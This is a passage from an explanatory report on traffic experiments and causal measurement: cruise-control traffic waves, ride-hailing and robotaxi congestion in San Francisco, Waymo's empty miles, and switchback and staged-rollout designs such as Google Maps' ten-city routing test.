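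The controlled car was meant to drive at the average speed of the traffic. When the car ahead sped up, the controlled car let a gap open so that it could avoid braking when the car ahead slowed down. In two experiments a computer controlled the speed, and in the third a trained driver did it by watching the speedometer. The table compares traffic during the first wave with the best period under control.

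| Who controlled the speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, given a target speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, given a target speed | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Computer, estimating the average speed itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Such a car has to shrink waves enough to offset the drivers who amplify them. If 20 drivers each amplify a dip by 10 percent, it becomes 6.7 times as large, so one car must cut the dip by 85 percent to cancel the growth. ACC is not designed to do this, because it keeps a fixed time gap and so copies most of what the car ahead does. The trained driver's success suggests that how a car follows the one ahead matters more than whether it is automated.

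These experiments give good evidence that the controlled car caused the improvement, because in the first two, waves returned when that car went back to ordinary driving. The size is less certain, because Stern and colleagues ran each version once and compared traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period. The benefit also depended on the target speed. In the first experiment, slightly fewer cars passed per hour at a target of 6.5 metres per second than during the wave. At 7.5 the wave almost disappeared, and at 8 it came back. A ring also has no neighbouring lanes from which drivers can cut into the gap ahead of the controlled car.

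### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 a research project called CIRCLES, whose members included several of Stern's co-authors, tested the idea by running 100 cars with modified cruise control in traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars received estimates of traffic conditions farther down the road, which ordinary ACC lacks. A roadside system called I-24 MOTION tracked every vehicle, so the researchers could also observe drivers who were not taking part.

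Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed over time and differences in speed between vehicles. This test was more realistic than a ring experiment because other drivers could change lanes and had no instructions about how to follow. But highway waves also grow and fade for other reasons, and researchers cannot repeat the same morning without the controlled car. A result for one car in one lane also does not show what all 100 cars achieved together.

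The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10 percent. Tracking a vehicle reveals its speed but not its fuel use, so the researchers estimated energy use with models of different vehicle types. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes tests of these models against real cars running on rollers in a laboratory. Such tests can make the conversion from speed to energy more reliable, but they cannot show how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars.

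### Testing a line before release

String instability is a system-wide effect, but manufacturers can find it before they sell any cars if they test a line of them. The Hungarian tests took two days, whereas a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A line test is quicker because the instability appears every time and grows with each additional car, while deaths are rare.

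Manufacturers had little reason to run such tests, because regulators treated ACC as a comfort feature and required no evidence of how it affected traffic. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend requiring string stability for ACC and any later automated driving system. Their results suggest that a useful test would include the shortest gap setting, hills and several sizes of disturbance. It should also measure how many cars get through in a given time, or a manufacturer could pass by making the gaps very long.

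Monitoring cars after release would reveal the same problem only slowly, because long lines of automated cars are rare until adoption is high. If half of all cars use adaptive cruise control and they mix at random with the rest, the chance that ten cars in a row all use it is about one in a thousand. At 90 percent adoption, the chance is about 35 percent.

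## Slow changes in how much people drive, 2010–2026

People may take years to change how much they drive, whereas a line of cars on cruise control can form a traffic wave within minutes. Planners use the term induced travel for the extra trips and miles people add because travel has become cheaper, quicker or more pleasant. They measure total driving in vehicle miles traveled, or VMT.

The cost of a trip includes money and time, and how much people mind the time depends on how they spend it. Suppose a commute takes 40 minutes, running the car costs $9 an hour, and the driver would pay $18 to avoid an hour at the wheel (the numbers are invented). The trip then costs ($9 + $18) × 40/60 = $18. If the commuter can read or sleep in a driverless car and minds the time half as much, an hour of travel costs $9 + $9 = $18. The commuter could then live 50% farther from work for the same total cost.

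People may add an evening out in their first week with a self-driving car, but they might not decide whether to replace a second car until it wears out, and bus companies adjust their routes even later. A short pilot would therefore detect at most the extra evening trips. Congestion limits the growth in driving because trips take longer on fuller roads.

Some passengers already seem to prefer robotaxis. Waymo's riders in the San Francisco Bay Area pay at least 10 percent more than for a ride with a human driver, according to the journalist David Zipper, quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *On autonomous vehicles and traffic*.

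### Ride-hailing in San Francisco

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft expected to reduce congestion because strangers could share a car, commuters could ride to a station instead of driving to work, and some people might give up their own cars. But ride-hailing drivers also add traffic when they drive empty between trips, and they hold up a lane when they stop. Surveys in several places found that 43 to 61 percent of trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not have been made without ride-hailing.

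By 2016 these services made up 15 percent of vehicle trips within San Francisco, 12 times as many as taxis. Nobody had run a trial, so researchers had to construct a comparison afterwards. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compared late 2010, when there was almost no ride-hailing, with late 2016. ("Transportation network company" is the legal term for a ride-hailing company in California.)

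The researchers had speeds for both years on about 1,450 stretches of road from INRIX, a traffic data company. They also collected the positions of waiting cars from the two largest companies' systems every five seconds for six weeks. A car disappeared from this feed when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so they could infer each trip.

San Francisco also grew between 2010 and 2016, from 545,000 to 703,000 jobs and from 805,000 to 876,000 people. To separate the effect of this growth from that of ride-hailing, the researchers used the city's travel model, which predicts where people go and how they get there. Planners had calibrated it to 2010, and it did not include ride-hailing. The researchers ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to estimate what traffic would have been without the new services.

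Delay rises faster than traffic, so the researchers converted each travel time into the amount of traffic that would produce it. Leaving out a correction for one rebuilt road, their fitted equation for each stretch and time of day is

change in traffic = 0.92 × change predicted by the city's model + 0.69 × ride-hailing cars + effect of stops

The second coefficient would be 0 if every ride-hailing car had replaced another car, and 1 if none had. A value of 0.69 means that 100 ride-hailing cars replaced about 31 others. Each pick-up or drop-off also disturbed the curb lane for an average of 145 seconds on major streets and 79 seconds on smaller ones.

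| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing (estimate) | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million (+7%) | 5.56 million (+13%) |
| Hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 (+22%) | 105,400 (+62%) |
| Average speed | 24.0 mph | 22.9 mph | 20.9 mph |

By these figures, ride-hailing caused 44 percent of the added miles and 64 percent of the added delay. The more familiar estimate, that it caused about half of the increase in congestion, comes from an October 2018 report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). That report drew on the same research, according to SFCTA's *Our latest research on ride-hail vehicles and congestion*.

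In 2016, ride-hailing increased miles driven by only 5.3 percent but delay by 33 percent. Many of the cars drove and stopped downtown, where the streets were already full. According to METRO Magazine's report on the 2018 study, ride-hailing had little effect in the west and south of the city.

### Objections to the San Francisco study

Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries or tourists might have caused the extra congestion. Erhardt and colleagues gave good reason to doubt that tourists were the cause. Visitor numbers rose by 22 percent, but this might have added only up to 1 percent to trips within the city, many of them on foot or by public transport. They had no data to settle whether deliveries were responsible. Online shopping adds vans to the road but also saves people trips to the shops, so its net effect is unclear. To explain the result, though, deliveries would have had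 to grow on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing.

The city's model also assumes that people with the same jobs, incomes and transport options travel as they did before. If some other change in habits followed the same pattern as ride-hailing, the analysis would wrongly attribute its effects to ride-hailing. The fitted equation explains only about 30 percent of the variation in how traffic changed. SFCTA funded Erhardt and colleagues' work and employed three of them while the city was considering a tax on ride-hailing trips. That is a reason to check the analysis, and the researchers published the data needed to do so.

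Studies of other places have disagreed. Z. Li, Y. Hong and Z. Zhang found in 2016 that congestion fell in American urban areas after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues object that this analysis recorded only the year Uber entered a market, not how much people used it, and that metropolitan averages can hide what happens downtown. A later nationwide analysis found that ride-hailing companies made congestion 0.9 percent more intense and made it last 4.5 percent longer (US DOT, *Transportation Network Companies Have Increased Congestion Intensity by 0.9 percent*, 2021). The San Francisco estimate is persuasive for a dense city centre, but other places may see much smaller effects.

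The expected benefits appeared slowly, if at all. San Francisco households owned an average of 1.08 cars in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016, although surveys elsewhere had found individual users who gave up a car. Companies in other cities sold between 13 and 20 percent of rides as shared, and on some of those rides the car never picked up a second passenger. A simulation of Lisbon had shown large benefits from sharing, but it assumed that everyone took part and that one operator matched all the passengers.

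### Chauffeurs as stand-ins for driverless cars

Mustapha Harb and Joan Walker, transport researchers at Berkeley, and their colleagues looked for a way to observe the habits people might form with driverless cars before such cars existed. People with a chauffeur can send the car on errands or to collect the children, and can work in the back seat, as they could with a driverless car.

Harb, Xiao and colleagues first tried this with 13 people in the Bay Area, including young adults, families and retirees, in *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). They tracked each person for three weeks, with a chauffeur only in the second. The participants made more trips and covered more miles with the chauffeur, especially in the evening and over longer distances. Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends* attributes the small sample to a limited budget.

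The team then repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. *Glimpse of the Future* reports that the researchers recruited them from a regional travel survey and chose households that differed in how much they drove, their income and other circumstances. Thirty-four households had 60 hours of chauffeur service for one week, and the other nine had 60 hours a week for two weeks.

*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* reports that households with a chauffeur made 25 percent more trips, and that the chauffeur was alone in the car for 85 percent of the added trips. Miles driven rose by 60 percent, and the chauffeur was alone for more than half of the added miles. Households whose members had difficulty getting around were among those whose mileage rose most, so some of the extra driving met a real need.

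The experiment measured how people behaved, whereas most forecasts rely on assumptions about behavior. But each household had a chauffeur for only one or two weeks. Some may have saved up errands for that period, which would exaggerate the effect, and none had time to respond by moving house or selling a car. They also didn't have to pay the price of a driverless car.

The experiment also included too few households for their extra driving to slow traffic around Sacramento. If every household drove 60 percent more, the roads would fill and people would abandon some of those trips. The experiment may therefore overstate how many miles full adoption would add, and it cannot show how much traffic would slow.

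### Cars that circle instead of parking

*The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) considers three ways a driverless car can avoid paying for parking after dropping its owner downtown: look for free parking farther away, go home, or drive around until its owner needs it.

Circling costs less per hour when traffic is slow, because the car covers fewer miles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that driving costs 50 cents a mile and parking costs $4 an hour. At 10 miles an hour, circling costs $5 an hour, so the car parks. Below 8 miles an hour, circling is cheaper. Once enough cars circle to push traffic below that speed, circling becomes cheaper for the rest too. Millard-Ball uses game theory to show that the cars gain from the congestion they create, even if nobody programs them to cooperate.

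In a paper, Millard-Ball used a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco to estimate that driverless cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, as few as 2,000 of these cars could slow downtown traffic to under 2 miles an hour.

No city has enough privately owned driverless cars to test this prediction. A small pilot wouldn't test it well either, because in the example above, parking would be cheaper than circling for the first few cars. One possible remedy is to charge cars for each hour they spend downtown, which would apply at any speed. A toll per mile would still make slow circling cheaper than fast circling.

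### Waymo's empty miles

Robotaxis drive some of their miles without passengers. Waymo must report its mileage every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses passenger services. The CPUC publishes the filings in *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, with some fields blacked out.

*Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up the filings from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in California and completed 13.8 million trips, with a passenger aboard for 53.6 percent of the miles. That share was 36 percent in the first month and stayed between 55 and 57 percent from mid-2025.

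The website Platform Aeronaut tabulates the same filings by month and has added those for the first half of 2026. The shares below come from its figures. The 2026 totals are slightly incomplete because some filings omit them.

| Period | Miles driven | Waiting for a request | On the way to a pick-up | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 1.3 million | 29.6% | 20.4% | 50.0% |
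| October–December 2024 | 9.0 million | 36.4% | 13.4% | 50.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 24.7 million | 30.8% | 13.0% | 56.2% |
| April–June 2026 | 28.1 million | 26.3% | 14.8% | 58.9% |

Larger fleets have usually had a car closer to the next passenger, and the share of miles driven empty fell from 50 percent in early 2024 to 41 percent in the spring of 2026. The number of empty miles per quarter still grew about eighteenfold over that period. Campaigner Luiza Hatlestad wrote that nearly half of Waymo's 121 million miles over 18 months had no passenger. According to the filings, the share was 43.7 percent.

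Human ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without passengers. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40 percent of their miles are empty, which would make Waymo about average. Erhardt and colleagues give only 20 percent for San Francisco in 2016, but their data didn't include cars after a driver accepted a ride, so that figure probably leaves out most of the driving to pick-ups. It is closest to comparable with the 26 percent of miles that Waymo's cars drove while waiting for a request.

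How much traffic a robotaxi adds depends on how its passengers would otherwise have traveled. A Waymo car has a passenger aboard for 58.9 percent of its miles, so it drives 1/0.589 = 1.70 miles for each mile of service. If the passenger would have driven the same route, each mile of service adds 0.70 miles of traffic. If the trip replaces a ride-hailing car that is empty for 40 percent of its miles, it adds almost nothing, and if it replaces a bus ride or a walk, it adds all 1.70 miles. The filings record the miles driven but not how passengers would otherwise have traveled.

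Shared rides could reduce total driving, but Waymo's trips have carried about 1.4 passengers on average, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign of little interest in sharing.

### Looking for robotaxis in city traffic

Waymo official Anthony Perez told Streetsblog NYC that the company wants people to use its service instead of their personal cars. The article, *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, points out that Waymo offered no proof that this was happening. Citing San Francisco's latest congestion report, the article also suggests that driving in the city has increased and that Waymo may be partly responsible.

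That report, SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), is more cautious. Driving had risen from its 2020 low but was still about 10 percent below its pre-pandemic level. SFCTA considers it "reasonable to expect" that robotaxis add miles and congestion, as ride-hailing did, but does not estimate how much.

Researchers who tried to repeat the earlier comparison of 2010 and 2016 would have trouble with the speed data. INRIX's figures showed traffic speeding up in August and September 2023, when it normally slows down. SFCTA suspects an error, which INRIX has not confirmed, and no longer compares speeds in 2023 with later ones. In that same August, California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout the city at all hours.

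The pandemic also changed travel far more than a robotaxi fleet could. Bay Area residents made 41 percent fewer weekday trips to, from and within San Francisco in 2023 than in 2019, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco Transportation Plan 2050++* (2025), and a larger share of those trips were by car. In the spring of 2026, Waymo drove about 310,000 miles a day in all of California. People drove about 9.5 million miles a day in San Francisco in mid-2025. Even if every Waymo mile had been in the city and none had replaced other driving, the fleet would have added only about 3 percent to driving there. Traffic counts on the city's streets had risen by 4 percent in the previous two years from all causes.

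A test on one street can remove some of this uncertainty. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, let Waymo use part of Market Street outside the busiest hours and found that public transport travel times were virtually the same in July and October 2025. This suggests that a small number of Waymo cars did not slow public transport on that street, but it does not measure how many people had started taking a robotaxi instead of a bus.

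### The forecast of six percent more driving

The best-known recent forecast comes from Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington. They combined earlier studies of how driverless cars would affect total driving (26 studies, according to Streetsblog USA's *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT*, 2026). Naz explains that the average was an increase of 5.95 percent (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*). The increase was about 5.3 percent for shared cars and about 6.9 percent for unshared cars. An earlier review by researchers in Vienna, described by Mobility Lab, expected privately owned driverless cars to add at least 15 percent.

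Mattingly has said that 6 percent more traffic would be enough to "break the road" at important junctions, though the blogger behind Off the Kuff thought 6 percent did not sound like much. The fourth-power delay formula from the Bureau of Public Roads supports Mattingly's concern. With 5.95 percent more traffic, each vehicle's delay is multiplied by 1.0595⁴, an increase of 26 percent. Total delay rises by 34 percent because there are also more vehicles. Erhardt and colleagues attributed a similar increase in delay, 33 percent, to ride-hailing, which added 5.3 percent to miles driven. The calculation assumes that the new traffic spreads over roads and hours in the same way as the old, so it would not apply to empty cars returning to the suburbs at midnight, which would cause far less delay.

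The six percent is less certain. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of the combined studies are simulations, many of which rely on travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. The models often assume that driverless cars make travel less burdensome and then calculate that people travel more. Averaging their results shows what researchers tend to assume without testing it.

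Riggs contrasts the forecasts with Waymo's record, in which the share of miles driven empty fell from about 63 to 44 percent. Much of that gain in efficiency came in the first few months, when the service was small. The falling share also does not show whether total driving has risen or fallen, because a fleet could halve its empty share and still add traffic by attracting people from buses. The chauffeur experiments are better evidence that people would drive more if they owned driverless cars, even if 60 percent is too high for a whole city.

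Riggs proposes a minimum standard for the operating data that future studies should use. Data on prices and passengers would improve the models, but a city also needs to know who gave up a car, who stopped taking the bus and who moved farther out. It could find out by surveying the same households for several years, starting before the service arrives and including people who never use it. If the survey eventually showed a large increase in driving, the city could stop the fleet from growing, but people who had already moved farther out would still have longer trips to work.

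## Experiments that measure a whole network during rollout, 2020–2026

Household surveys can show who moved house or stopped taking the bus, but they take years. New route advice can change traffic the same day. Because the company behind the app decides who gets the advice and when, it can measure the whole network during the rollout.

Software companies usually judge a change with an A/B test. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups' average results, usually after at least a week. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao name interference as one of the two main limitations of such tests. Interference occurs on a shared road, for example, when drivers with the new version change the traffic for everyone else.

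Take a town where the average trip, in minutes, depends on an app's adoption share p as follows (the numbers are invented):

Users: T(p) = 24 + 8p

Others: C(p) = 30 + 2p

Everyone, on average: Y(p) = 30 − 4p + 6p²

In a 10 percent pilot, users' trips take 24.8 minutes and other drivers' trips take 30.2, so an A/B test shows a saving of 5.4 minutes. But 0.2 minutes of that difference is time that users have added to other drivers' trips. The town's average trip has fallen by 0.34 minutes, from 30 to 29.66. At full adoption, the average trip takes 32 minutes, two minutes longer than before the app.

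The gap between the groups can also understate the benefit. If app users leave a crowded road, the drivers who stay on it get through faster too. Cornacchia and colleagues expect this underestimate in their simulations because both groups share the same streets. An analyst cannot tell from the two averages alone which error has occurred.

### Randomising whole areas

One remedy is to randomize by area instead of by person. The experimenter divides a region into areas with little travel between them and, for each area, randomly gives the new version to everyone or to no one. The difference in outcomes between the two groups of areas estimates Y(1) − Y(0), because drivers in a treated area share the road with other treated drivers.

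This works only if effects stay inside the areas. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, point out that many networks have no clear boundaries, and that the error grows with the number of links between clusters. In a simulation from *Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference*, each person had an average of five links inside their own cluster and 0.9 to the other nine clusters. If half the clusters got a treatment and every link carried the same spillover, comparing treated with untreated clusters would miss about a sixth of the spillovers.

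Traffic that leaves one area may also move to another, as may have happened in Englewood after Leonia closed its streets. New advice could shorten trips by a minute in five districts by sending cars through five others, where trips become a minute longer. Comparing the two groups would then show a saving of two minutes, although the region has gained nothing.

Whole cities have better boundaries, but there are fewer of them and they differ from one another. Suppose that, for unrelated reasons, the change in average trip time during the test varies between cities with a standard deviation of one minute. An experimenter who could put every driver in a city on the app would need about five cities in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the two-minute loss. But an app company controls only the advice its own users get. If they make up a tenth of drivers, the test has to detect the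 0.34-minute gain instead, which requires about 136 cities in each group.

### Switching a city on and off

A switchback experiment turns a change on and off for a whole city or market in alternating periods and compares those periods. Ride-hailing companies use this design to test prices, because a new fare for some drivers changes how much work is left for the others.

Bojinov and colleagues describe how such a test works. The company might divide two weeks into 336 one-hour periods. At times chosen in advance, it tosses a coin to decide whether the change will be on or off until the next toss. It records a citywide result for each period, such as the share of ride requests that find a driver. The company doesn't need to know how drivers affect one another, because everyone in the city has the same version at any moment.

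The main complication is carryover, when the effect of one period lasts into the next. A queue that forms at 8:50 is still there at 9:00, whichever version is running by then. If effects last m periods, the analyst can use a period only if the change stayed on, or stayed off, throughout that period and the m before it. Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, usually fades within one or two hours.

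Suppose the carryover in a switchback experiment lasts two hours. If the company tosses a coin every hour to choose which version to run, an hour is usable only when its toss matches the previous two, which happens a quarter of the time. If it tosses every six hours, about five sixths of the hours are usable, but two weeks then contain only 56 tosses instead of 336, which makes the result less precise. Bojinov and colleagues worked out schedules that minimize the worst-case uncertainty. They also suggest running several switchbacks to find out how long the carryover lasts.

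Their method assumes that people do not react to a setting before it takes effect. That is reasonable when passengers don't know the next hour's price. If a company announced that fares would be low on Thursday, some people would put off Wednesday's trips, so Wednesday would be a poor comparison.

In a single city, a storm that happens to arrive while the change is on can also skew the result. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) extends the design to several units, such as cities, each with its own series of tosses. A storm or holiday that affects every city then falls on some with the change on and others with it off.

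A switchback experiment measures the effect of a change at the company's current share of users. A ride-hailing company testing fares can switch all its customers to the new version, and the effect of doing so is usually what it wants to know. A navigation company with 30 percent of a city's drivers can learn what happens when those drivers get new advice, but not what would happen if every driver in the city did.

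### Extrapolating from a staged rollout

Companies often introduce changes in steps. Cortez and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn, which might expand a new feature to 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 percent of users over five days. They call this a staggered rollout and show how to use it to estimate the total effect of full adoption.

Every user gets a random number between 0 and 1. At a stage with adoption share p, every user whose number is below p has the feature, so users gain the feature as p rises and nobody loses it. The company measures the average outcome for all users, including those without the feature, once before the rollout and again at each stage. It then fits a curve to these averages and extends the curve to p = 1.

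The shape of the curve depends on how people affect one another. In the model of Yu and colleagues, spillovers add up, so the average changes along a straight line, and a baseline and one later measurement are enough. Other effects occur only when two people both have the treatment. For example, on a side street where delay grows in proportion to traffic, your car delays mine only if the app has sent us both there. If a fraction p of people have the app, the chance that two randomly chosen people both have it is p², so the curve is quadratic.

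If effects depend on combinations of up to β treated people, the average outcome is a polynomial of degree β. Cortez and colleagues imagine an online "hangout room" for up to five people, which would need a polynomial of degree five. The experimenter needs to know how large the combinations can be, but not who affects whom.

In the town with the app, a straight line through the results at 0 and 10 percent predicts that full adoption will save 3.4 minutes. Adding a stage at 30 percent makes it possible to fit a quadratic. The three averages are 30, 29.66 and 29.34 minutes, and the quadratic through them gives

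Y(1) − Y(0) = 20Y(0) − 35Y(0.1) + 15Y(0.3) = 600 − 1,038.1 + 440.1 = +2 minutes

The formula gives the two-minute loss exactly. The average trip got shorter at each stage, but the improvement between the 10 and 30 percent stages was too small for the number of drivers who joined.

Real measurements contain errors, and the large weights in the formula magnify them. If the three averages have independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of the estimate is √(20² + 35² + 15²) ≈ 43 times as large. A typical error of three seconds (0.05 minutes) in each average therefore produces a typical error of about 2.2 minutes in the estimate, which is larger than the effect.

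With stages at 0, 30 and 60 percent, the formula is

Y(1) − Y(0) = [5Y(0) − 40Y(0.3) + 35Y(0.6)] / 9

The multiplier falls to about 6, so the same three-second errors produce an error of 0.3 minutes. The table applies this calculation to other schedules. Its last column gives the number of days the company would need at each stage to reduce the typical error of the estimate to one minute, assuming that the town's average trip time varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of one minute.

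| Adoption shares measured | Curve fitted | Errors multiplied by | Result of 0.05-minute errors | Days at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20% | Quadratic | 87 | 4.4 minutes | 7,600 |
| 0, 10, 30% | Quadratic | 43 | 2.2 minutes | 1,850 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60% | Cubic | 27 | 1.4 minutes | 750 |
| 0, 30, 60% | Quadratic | 6 | 0.3 minutes | 35 |

The LinkedIn schedule in the first row is good for catching a faulty feature before it reaches many people. It is impractical for predicting full adoption on this curve, because each stage would have to last more than 20 years. Most of the information comes from the late stages, when the system already affects most of the town. In this example, the average trip at 60 percent is still slightly shorter than before the app, but nobody would know that before trying it.

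How much this matters depends on the system. A company can withdraw route advice in an afternoon, but it would have to build a fleet of driverless cars before they could make up 60 percent of a city's traffic, and some of the harm could be permanent.

*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) examines a compromise that confines the rollout to selected clusters. In a region of 20 similar towns, a company could reach 60 percent of drivers in four towns, or only 12 percent of the region's drivers. Traffic across the town boundaries would cause the same problem as in an area-randomised test.

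### When the curve is wrong

Better measurement cannot correct a forecast based on a curve of the wrong shape. In the version of Pigou's example where delay on the narrow road grows with the fourth power of traffic, the average trip takes 60 minutes when nobody uses the app, 42.1 minutes at 30 percent adoption, 28.7 minutes at 60 percent, and 60 minutes again when everybody uses it. The quadratic through the first three points predicts that full adoption will save 42.5 minutes per trip, when it actually saves none.

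Like the additive model, the polynomials of Cortez and colleagues generally exclude thresholds. They also generally exclude saturation, where further treatment has no more effect. A quadratic can always fit three averages exactly, so the company needs at least one more stage to test it. In the Pigou example, the quadratic predicts a trip of 22.1 minutes at 80 percent adoption, but the true time is 31.7 minutes. A sensible stopping rule would pause the rollout when the result of a new stage differs from the prediction by more than measurement error can explain, even if trips are still much shorter than at the start.

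Road measurements can help in choosing a curve. Kreindler (2022), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, found that delay in Bangalore rose linearly with traffic density, which makes a simple curve more plausible there. In a field experiment, he charged commuters for driving at busy times and used GPS data to see how they changed their departure times. He then simulated how congestion would change if the charges applied more widely. This approach needs far fewer participants than a citywide test, but the accuracy of the simulated result depends on the traffic model.

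The method also attributes everything that changes during the rollout to the system. If unrelated growth in traffic adds 0.1 minutes between one stage and the next, the schedule of 0, 30 and 60 percent overstates the delay from full adoption by a third of a minute. Longer stages don't correct this. If a company can withdraw the advice, it could run the stages in random order, with 60 percent of users on the new version one day and none the next. Cortez and colleagues accept that when a treatment is reversible, experimenters may drop the rule that nobody loses it.

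### Google Maps in ten American cities

Google had enough users to try a switchback on real city traffic. In June 2026 its researchers published "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions" in *Nature Cities*. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe it as the first large real-world study of whether navigation apps can improve traffic. Their collaborators included Théophile Cabannes and Alexandre Bayen, who had proposed years earlier that apps spread drivers over several routes.

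The team selected ten large cities, partly for their congestion and partly because they had data for checking the results. In each, it chose about 100 stretches of road with recurring jams or very heavy traffic at peak times. For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between its ordinary routing and a modified version. The modified version penalized the chosen stretches when it compared routes, so a driver whose best route used one of them might get an alternative that took about as long on similar kinds of road. The app could still recommend the route through a chosen stretch if it was clearly quicker. The recommendation changed for less than 2 percent of the trips Google observed.

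Switching daily suits traffic because most queues disappear overnight. A week has an odd number of days, so strict alternation also puts each weekday in both groups equally often.

Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by a median of about 2 percent, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. The team also measured every road that had gained or lost traffic because of the new routes. Speeds on this much larger set rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent during the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, drivers moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took a small share of the extra traffic.

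The measurements on other roads are the most important part of the study. If the team had measured only the chosen stretches, it could have counted a jam that moved to a nearby road as a success. According to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), diverted drivers lost about 30 seconds, while drivers who stayed on the relieved roads got through faster. An ordinary A/B test would have compared these two groups and counted the second group's gain as evidence against the new routes, which might have made the change look harmful.

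RedState is a partisan conservative site and its article attacks Google, but its figures give a sense of scale. The article puts the average saving at 0.25 percent of a trip, about a fortieth of the normal day-to-day variation in a commute. On a 30-minute trip, that is 4.5 seconds saved against a variation of three minutes. Drivers lost 30 seconds on less than 2 percent of trips, which averages to less than 0.6 seconds across all trips. Speeds rose by 4.56 percent in Los Angeles and by 3.3 percent in Atlanta, where the app moved some drivers from Interstate 85 to Interstate 285.

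The 0.35 percent gain on all affected roads is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation than the 2 percent gain on the chosen stretches. Six months of strict alternation gives about 91 days of each kind in a city, or 910 across all ten. If days and cities varied independently, the team would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.35 percent change in speed as long as average speeds on the affected roads varied by no more than about 2.7 percent from day to day. That limit applies after allowing for differences between weekdays, and a heavy storm can easily change speeds by more. The team's statistical model combined information across cities and hours, which helps with noise but makes the result depend partly on how similar the model assumes them to be.

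### Who can check the result

Google designed the experiment, changed the routes, and collected and analysed the data. RedState reports that all its authors work or used to work for Google Research, and that the company released its statistical code but kept the trip and traffic data confidential. Nature Cities had the paper peer-reviewed, but reviewers can assess a method without being able to repeat the measurements. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a company with an interest in showing that its app helps cities should let others test that claim.

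A city could do a partial check without anyone's trip records if Google published the list of chosen roads and the calendar of modified days. The city could then compare speeds from its own road sensors on modified and unmodified days. It could also look at streets that Google did not count as affected.

RedState's main complaint is that Google did not tell drivers about the experiment. Advance notice of the daily schedule might have spoiled the comparison, because some drivers would have ignored the app on modified days. Google could have announced the experiment in general terms and published the schedule afterwards. Even then, drivers who don't use Google Maps would have had no practical way to opt out, because the experiment also changed the traffic around them.

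### From two percent to a whole city

The study gives good reason to think that small diversions can relieve busy roads without just moving the jam elsewhere, but it does not show how many drivers an app should divert. The alternative roads had room for the diverted trips, which were less than 2 percent of the total, but they might fill up if the app diverted 10 percent. Simulations of Italian cities have found that benefits can reverse as adoption grows. Google could raise the artificial penalty in steps, alternate days at each step, and stop when speeds across all affected roads no longer improve.

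When Google sends drivers away from a highway, a competing app may detect from live traffic data that the highway is moving well and send its own users there. The ten-city result already includes any such response during the test, but it might change if every company adopted the same method.

The experiment also did not measure the effect of navigation apps themselves, because people used Google Maps on both kinds of day, and on ordinary days it recommended routes as usual. A switchback that turned off all navigation for a day would come closer to measuring Y(0), but drivers who have relied on an app for ten years may not find their way as they did before it existed.

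### Slow changes and rare events

None of these designs detects changes in habits that take longer than the experiment. If each stage of a rollout lasts a few weeks, for example, the curve predicts the effects of full adoption from the behavior of people who have not yet adapted.

Running a daily switchback for three years would not solve this. Commuters deciding whether to move farther from work consider their usual trip, which is a mix of modified and ordinary days. Those who move then drive on both kinds of day, so the extra traffic slows both and mostly cancels out of the comparison, leaving an apparent gain close to the original one. To measure slow adaptation, the company would have to leave the change on in some cities and off in others for years, which few companies would agree to.

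An experiment can miss a rare failure because the system runs for too little time. If a failure stops a whole network once every three years on average, a six-month switchback in one city, with the system on for half the days, has a 92 percent chance of missing it. Running the experiment in ten cities would give more chances to see a local failure, such as a flooded road that the software mishandles, but would not help detect an outage of a server on which all ten depend.

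## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together, 2023–2026

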